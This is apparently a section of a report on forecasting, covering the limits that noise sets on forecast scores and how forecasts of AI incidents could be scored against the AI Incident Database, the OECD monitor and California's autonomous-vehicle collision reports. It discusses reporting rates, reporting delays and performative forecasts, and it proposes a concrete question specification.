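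Alexander's main objection is that some domains are harder to predict than others. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. Betting markets improve on a constant forecast of 50 percent by about 0.04 Brier points for sports, while Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13 for questions that are mostly about geopolitics.

The 2010 study had already addressed part of this objection by repeating the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing team. The root-mean-squared error was 13.0 and 13.2 points for two betting markets and 13.5 for the simple model, so the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander replies that the much larger improvement on geopolitical questions still shows that sports are unusually hard to predict.

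A small gain over a simple model does not show how much of the remaining error is noise. Suppose the model has a Brier score of 0.220 and a market scores 0.207, which is a 3 percent improvement in root-mean-squared error. If the noise is 0.20, the market has removed about two-thirds of the model's error above the noise. If the noise is 0.10, it has removed only a ninth. Reeves's percentages are therefore compatible with a market close to the limit set by the noise or far from it.

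Alexander's comparison shows that a limit estimated from sports cannot apply to geopolitics. A constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, so the noise is at most about 0.21 for the sports questions and 0.12 for the Metaculus questions, given the information these forecasters used. The professionals' remaining 0.12 could be almost entirely noise, or mostly error that a better forecaster could remove.

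Alexander also estimates future gains by analogy, for example with how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. On these estimates, the best possible AI would raise a market's probability from 50 percent to between 54 and 62 percent, on average, for events that later happen. However, chess offers little evidence about noise because its rules involve no chance.

A lower limit for the noise would require replicates or modelling assumptions, and neither is easy to obtain for elections and wars. If an AI system using the same information scored well below 0.12 on comparable questions, part of the professionals' error must have been avoidable. Without such a limit, a plateau in AI scores would be harder to interpret, because it could come from noise or from errors that all the systems share.

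## Scoring forecasts against records of AI incidents

To score a forecast of AI incidents, someone has to count the incidents afterwards. Two public records cover AI incidents of every kind, and both rely mainly on news reports.

### What the two main records count

The AI Incident Database collects reports that members of the public submit and editors review. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system helped to harm, or nearly harm, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they do not verify every allegation.

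Each incident has one ID, and editors attach every report of the same event to it. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, both reports count as one incident. Repeated events are harder to separate. Incident 1547, for example, covers Waymo robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The fault appears to be the one behind the construction-zone recall described earlier, in which the events happened on different days and in different places. Editors may also split related events, giving a coordinated campaign one ID and a notable episode within it another.

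The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes its automated monitor in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort news events into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges duplicates. The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a month after an accident might therefore add a new incident to the OECD's count, whereas in the AI Incident Database it would add a report to the existing incident.

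The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times that in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, while the AI Incident Database had passed 1,780 IDs by late 2026, judging by its page on *Large language model developers*. The gap is partly due to the OECD's inclusion of hazards, which recently included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

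Past counts in both records also change. The OECD's record showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but only about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September, so the OECD has apparently removed or merged some. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for past years.

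The number of new incident IDs is a poor measure of how many incidents are happening. Editors added 148 IDs from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, but some of the later batch came from a deliberate search through older coverage in Kosovo (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Only about a third of the first 122 IDs in that batch have incident dates within the three months. Someone forecasting the number of new IDs would have had to predict what the editors would choose to research.

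### The public-health study of autonomous vehicles

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to judge the course of AI incidents from incomplete counts, as health agencies often have to do for epidemics. They defined six phases, from no evidence of a harm, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare and under control. They tested whether statistical models could identify a harm's phase from the AI Incident Database.

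Autonomous vehicles made a good test because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The database had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, with 565 reports, over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. It had no incidents in 57 percent of those months. The average delay between incident and report was 170 days.

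From 2019 onward, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not significant. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

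The two series moved in opposite directions when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's risk measure rose, though not significantly, and the researchers attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage.

Chance explains some of the mismatch, because the reported counts are small. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 6, and journalists report a random 6 percent of them, which would give about as many incidents as the database has. The correlation between reported and actual counts would be about 0.4, even with a constant reporting rate. The observed correlation is lower still. Journalists' attention may have shifted over time, and the database also includes near misses and incidents outside California, which the collision record does not.

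Abraham and colleagues conclude that a model cannot determine the phase from the database alone, and that experts should decide, using the model's output as one piece of evidence. To illustrate, they read the incident reports and identified three turning points, which were Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The test was not blind, because the same researchers had analysed the California data. They concede that these turning points reflect changes in the scale of deployment, not in the risk per vehicle.

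Expert judgement may be better for deciding policy, but it is difficult to score. A forecast of "rapid expansion" can be judged right or wrong only if someone specifies beforehand which counts would qualify as rapid expansion.

### When half the incidents go unreported

Suppose a register captures a random half of all incidents. In the running example, quiet deployments then average 0.5 recorded incidents per quarter and busy ones average 1.5, instead of 1 and 3. Forecaster A still predicts 1.2 and 2.8. A new forecaster, E, predicts 0.5 and 1.5. Their expected squared errors are:

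| Counts used for scoring | Forecaster A | Forecaster E |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 2.04 | 3.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| Recorded incidents, doubled | 4.04 | 5.25 |

E scores 1.21 worse than A when every incident counts, but 1.09 better when only recorded incidents count. Collecting more data from the same register would make the wrong ranking look more certain. E would be the better forecaster for someone interested in how many incidents will be recorded, such as an insurer that pays only reported claims.

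A stable, known reporting rate solves most of the problem. If the rate is r, dividing each recorded count by r gives a number whose mean is the true expected count. The weights for incomplete follow-up work for the same reason. In the example, doubling the counts restores A's lead of 1.21. Halving the forecasts instead gives the same ranking, because every penalty is a quarter of what it is with doubled counts.

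The correction can't recover the information in the missing incidents. It raises the noise from 2 to 4, so the scorer needs about twice as many deployments for the same precision.

If the reporting rate is stable but unknown, the scorer can still test how well forecasters divide incidents among deployments. Busy deployments produce three-quarters of all incidents, and they account for the same share of recorded incidents if every deployment has the same reporting rate. E predicts this share exactly, while A predicts 70 percent. However, the scorer cannot tell which forecaster has the right overall level of incidents.

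Differences in reporting rates can completely hide differences in incident rates between deployments. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that news-based databases tend to over-represent dramatic events and those reported in English. Suppose the register captures 90 percent of incidents at quiet deployments, where any failure is newsworthy, but 30 percent at busy ones. Both groups then average 0.9 recorded incidents. A scorer who divides this by the overall reporting rate of 45 percent gets an average of 2 for each group. Forecaster B, who always predicts 2, now seems to have no model error, while Forecaster A seems to have a model error of 0.64.

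A change in the reporting rate can also distort the ranking of forecasters. Suppose the scorer doubles the recorded counts because the reporting rate was 50 percent in the past, but a new law has raised that rate to 80 percent. The adjusted counts then average 1.6 and 4.8, and Forecaster C, who predicts one incident too many everywhere, would beat A by 1.68. The scorer cannot detect this mistake from the recorded counts alone, because they would look the same if the reporting rate had stayed at 50 percent and incidents had risen by 60 percent. Detecting the change requires a second, more complete record, such as California's collision reports.

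A swing in media attention also works like the shared shocks described earlier, because it raises or lowers the recorded incident counts for many deployments at once.

### Late reports and changing use

The recorded number of incidents in a quarter keeps growing after the quarter ends because some incidents are reported late. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) describes how these delays create a false impression that cyber incidents are declining, and finds that the delays differ between industries. Scoring forecasts before the late reports arrive will therefore favour forecasters who predict too few incidents, especially in industries that report slowly.

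The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the autonomous-vehicle delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the average to 170 days. If incidents are spread evenly through a quarter and their first reports follow this curve, about 60 percent of the incidents that will eventually be reported have been reported by the last day of the quarter, 78 percent three months later and 89 percent a year later. The editors then need more time to add them to the database.

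Abraham and colleagues adjust for missing reports by increasing recent counts. In their series of deepfake incidents, one incident in the latest month can count as five. This reduces the bias but adds noise, as large censoring weights do. For scoring, it is simpler to ask every forecaster how many incidents will be on record by the same cut-off date, and to wait until then. The organiser should save a copy of the record on that date.

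A change in exposure, here the number of tasks performed, can also distort the comparison. Suppose the forecasts in the running example assume a certain number of tasks, but operators of the busy deployments unexpectedly double their use. The true expected count there rises from 3 to 6. C's forecast of 4 is now closer than A's 2.8, although A's estimate of the incident rate per task was more accurate. If the organiser scales each forecast by actual use, A's becomes 5.6 and C's becomes 8, so A's is again much closer.

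This scaling is fair only if the amount of use does not depend on the incidents. Cruise stopped driving because of an incident, so its low mileage afterwards was partly a result of what the forecaster was trying to predict. Scaling by actual miles would then lower the expected count in the very quarters that had a serious incident. Organisers can instead ask forecasters to predict the count without knowing the amount of use, and to forecast the amount of use separately. They can then see whether an error came from the forecast of the incident rate or the forecast of use.

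For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows the exposure. Abraham and colleagues had to use the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for how much people use deepfake tools. Even their mileage figures do not quite match the incidents. They divide 39 incidents by 23.4 million miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, but all the miles were driven in California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

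The choice of what to count can matter more than any of these corrections. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But the number of harmful conversations those incidents represented rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised harm to large groups of users. A forecast of "self-harm incidents" would be impossible to score unless the forecaster specified whether to count database incidents or harmful conversations.

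### Forecasts that change the count

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome, as when an operator adds safeguards after a warning. Write μ(x) for the true expected count after the forecaster publishes x, and v(x) for the variance of the count. The expected squared error is

(x − μ(x))² + v(x).

This is still model error plus noise, but the forecast now affects both terms. The noise is no longer the same for every forecaster, so comparing scores may not show who was better informed.

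Honest forecasting may become impossible when the published forecast changes the count. Suppose a busy deployment has an expected count of 3, but its operator adds safeguards that halve it to 1.5 whenever the forecast is 2.5 or more. A forecast of 3 then leads to 1.5 incidents on average, a forecast of 1.5 leads to 3, and no forecast equals the average count it leads to. With Poisson counts, the expected squared error is 3.75 for a forecast of 3 and 5.25 for a forecast of 1.5. The lowest possible value is 2.5, for a forecast of 2.5, which is just high enough to trigger the safeguards but is one incident above the resulting average.

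If the operator responds gradually, a self-consistent forecast may exist. Suppose the expected count is 4.5 − 0.5x, where x is the forecast, so that each extra predicted incident prevents half an incident. A forecast of 3 is then self-consistent, because it leads to an expected count of 3. However, a forecast of about 3.11 has the lowest expected squared error, because the slight exaggeration prevents some incidents and so reduces the variance of the count.

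In this example the exaggeration is small and does some good, but with yes-or-no events the incentive can be harmful. A forecaster with enough influence could improve its score by making an incident almost inevitable and then predicting it, because the noise in the Brier score shrinks as an event becomes more certain.

Operators of AI systems sometimes react fast enough for this to matter. Uber stopped testing its autonomous vehicles within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018, according to Abraham and colleagues. Uber was responding to a death, and a forecast would probably have less effect.

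One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, which, unlike sealed forecasts, let the operator act on the warnings. In the example with the threshold, the forecaster would predict 3 incidents without the safeguards and 1.5 with them. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked for each deployment. If the forecasts influence the operator's choice, a forecaster could still get a better score by steering the operator towards the option with the less noisy incident count.

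Some randomness in the operator's choice removes this incentive. Let πₖ be the probability that the operator chooses option k, let xₖ be the forecast for that option and let Nₖ be the count that would follow. The scorer divides the penalty for the chosen option by πₖ. The expected penalty is then

Σₖ πₖ × E(Nₖ − xₖ)²/πₖ = Σₖ E(Nₖ − xₖ)².

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them and does best by reporting the true expected count for each option. Every option needs a known, positive probability. A probability of 0.1 multiplies an option's penalty by ten, which makes the score much noisier.

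Few operators would let chance decide whether they install a safeguard. It may be more practical to choose at random which operators see the forecasts, and to score only the deployments whose operators don't see them. Comparing the two groups would also show how many incidents the forecasts prevented. But if a forecast shown to one operator leads a developer to fix a shared model, deployments in both groups will benefit. The organiser would then have to randomise whole model families instead of single deployments. Withholding forecasts would be hard to justify if the incidents could injure people.

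### Existing forecasts and reporting duties

Some forecasts of AI incident counts exist, but nobody appears to have published scores for them. Abraham and colleagues predicted 0.8 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The 95 percent interval for each month ran from −0.9 to 2.5, which includes impossible negative counts. For deepfake incidents over the 12 months after September 2025, their three models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month. The average monthly count over that year could easily show which prediction was closest.

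Both forecast periods are over, but neither forecast includes a date for closing the record. The autonomous-vehicle forecast of 0.8 incidents a month comes to about ten for the year. At least four robotaxi incidents from that year entered the database only between May and July 2026, so a scorer who closed the record in March 2026 would have missed them.

The law does not yet require a combined public record of AI incidents. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. But nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that applies from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss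 of control, and neither requires public disclosure. In May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI. Australia has since announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reporting, according to an entry in the OECD monitor.

A regulator could still use these laws to run a forecasting comparison by collecting sealed forecasts, scoring them against its confidential reports and publishing only the scores. The EU's reports would be more useful for this than those under the California and New York laws, because most developers will probably have no qualifying events under the state laws in most quarters.

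### A forecast that someone could score

Mengesha and colleagues recommend a standard form for questions about incidents, which specifies the kind of event to count, the period, the subjects, and their opportunity for harm. A forecasting comparison also needs a reporting cut-off and a rule for grouping dependent outcomes.

California's collision reports are the best available record for a first attempt. The question could be: "For each company on this list, how many collisions between 1 January and 31 March 2027 will it have reported to the state by 30 April?" The full specification might be:

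| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Unit | One company that holds a California permit to test autonomous vehicles on 31 December 2026 |
| Event | A collision on a public road that the company must report to the state; a crash involving several of its vehicles counts once |
| Exposure | Autonomous test miles in California, which each forecaster predicts separately |
| Window | Collisions dated 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
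| Reporting cut-off | Reports filed by 30 April 2027, when the organiser saves a copy of the record |
| Cluster | All companies in the quarter together, as one observation |
| Forecast | A probability for every possible count, due by 31 December 2026 and sealed until the window closes |
| Main score | The Poisson score for the expected count |

Companies have ten days to report a collision, so a cut-off 30 days after the window closes should capture nearly all reports. If a company stops testing early, the organiser still scores forecasts of its collisions over the whole window, as with a shutdown. Companies report mileage once a year, so those figures will arrive later. The organiser can publish the main scores in May and the comparison of exposure forecasts once the mileage figures are available.

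A software release or a change in the reporting rules could affect many collisions at once, so each quarter counts as one cluster. The organiser should therefore plan for several years of rounds with the same rules. Waymo will probably account for most of the collisions, so the organiser should also publish separate scores for each company.

For chatbots and most other AI systems, the organiser would have to use a news-based record. The organiser could take a saved copy of the AI Incident Database and count each incident ID with an incident date in the window as one event. This would test how well forecasters predict recorded incidents, and the organiser should describe the results that way. A cut-off a year after the window would capture most late news reports, but the count would still depend on which older incidents the editors had chosen to research by then.
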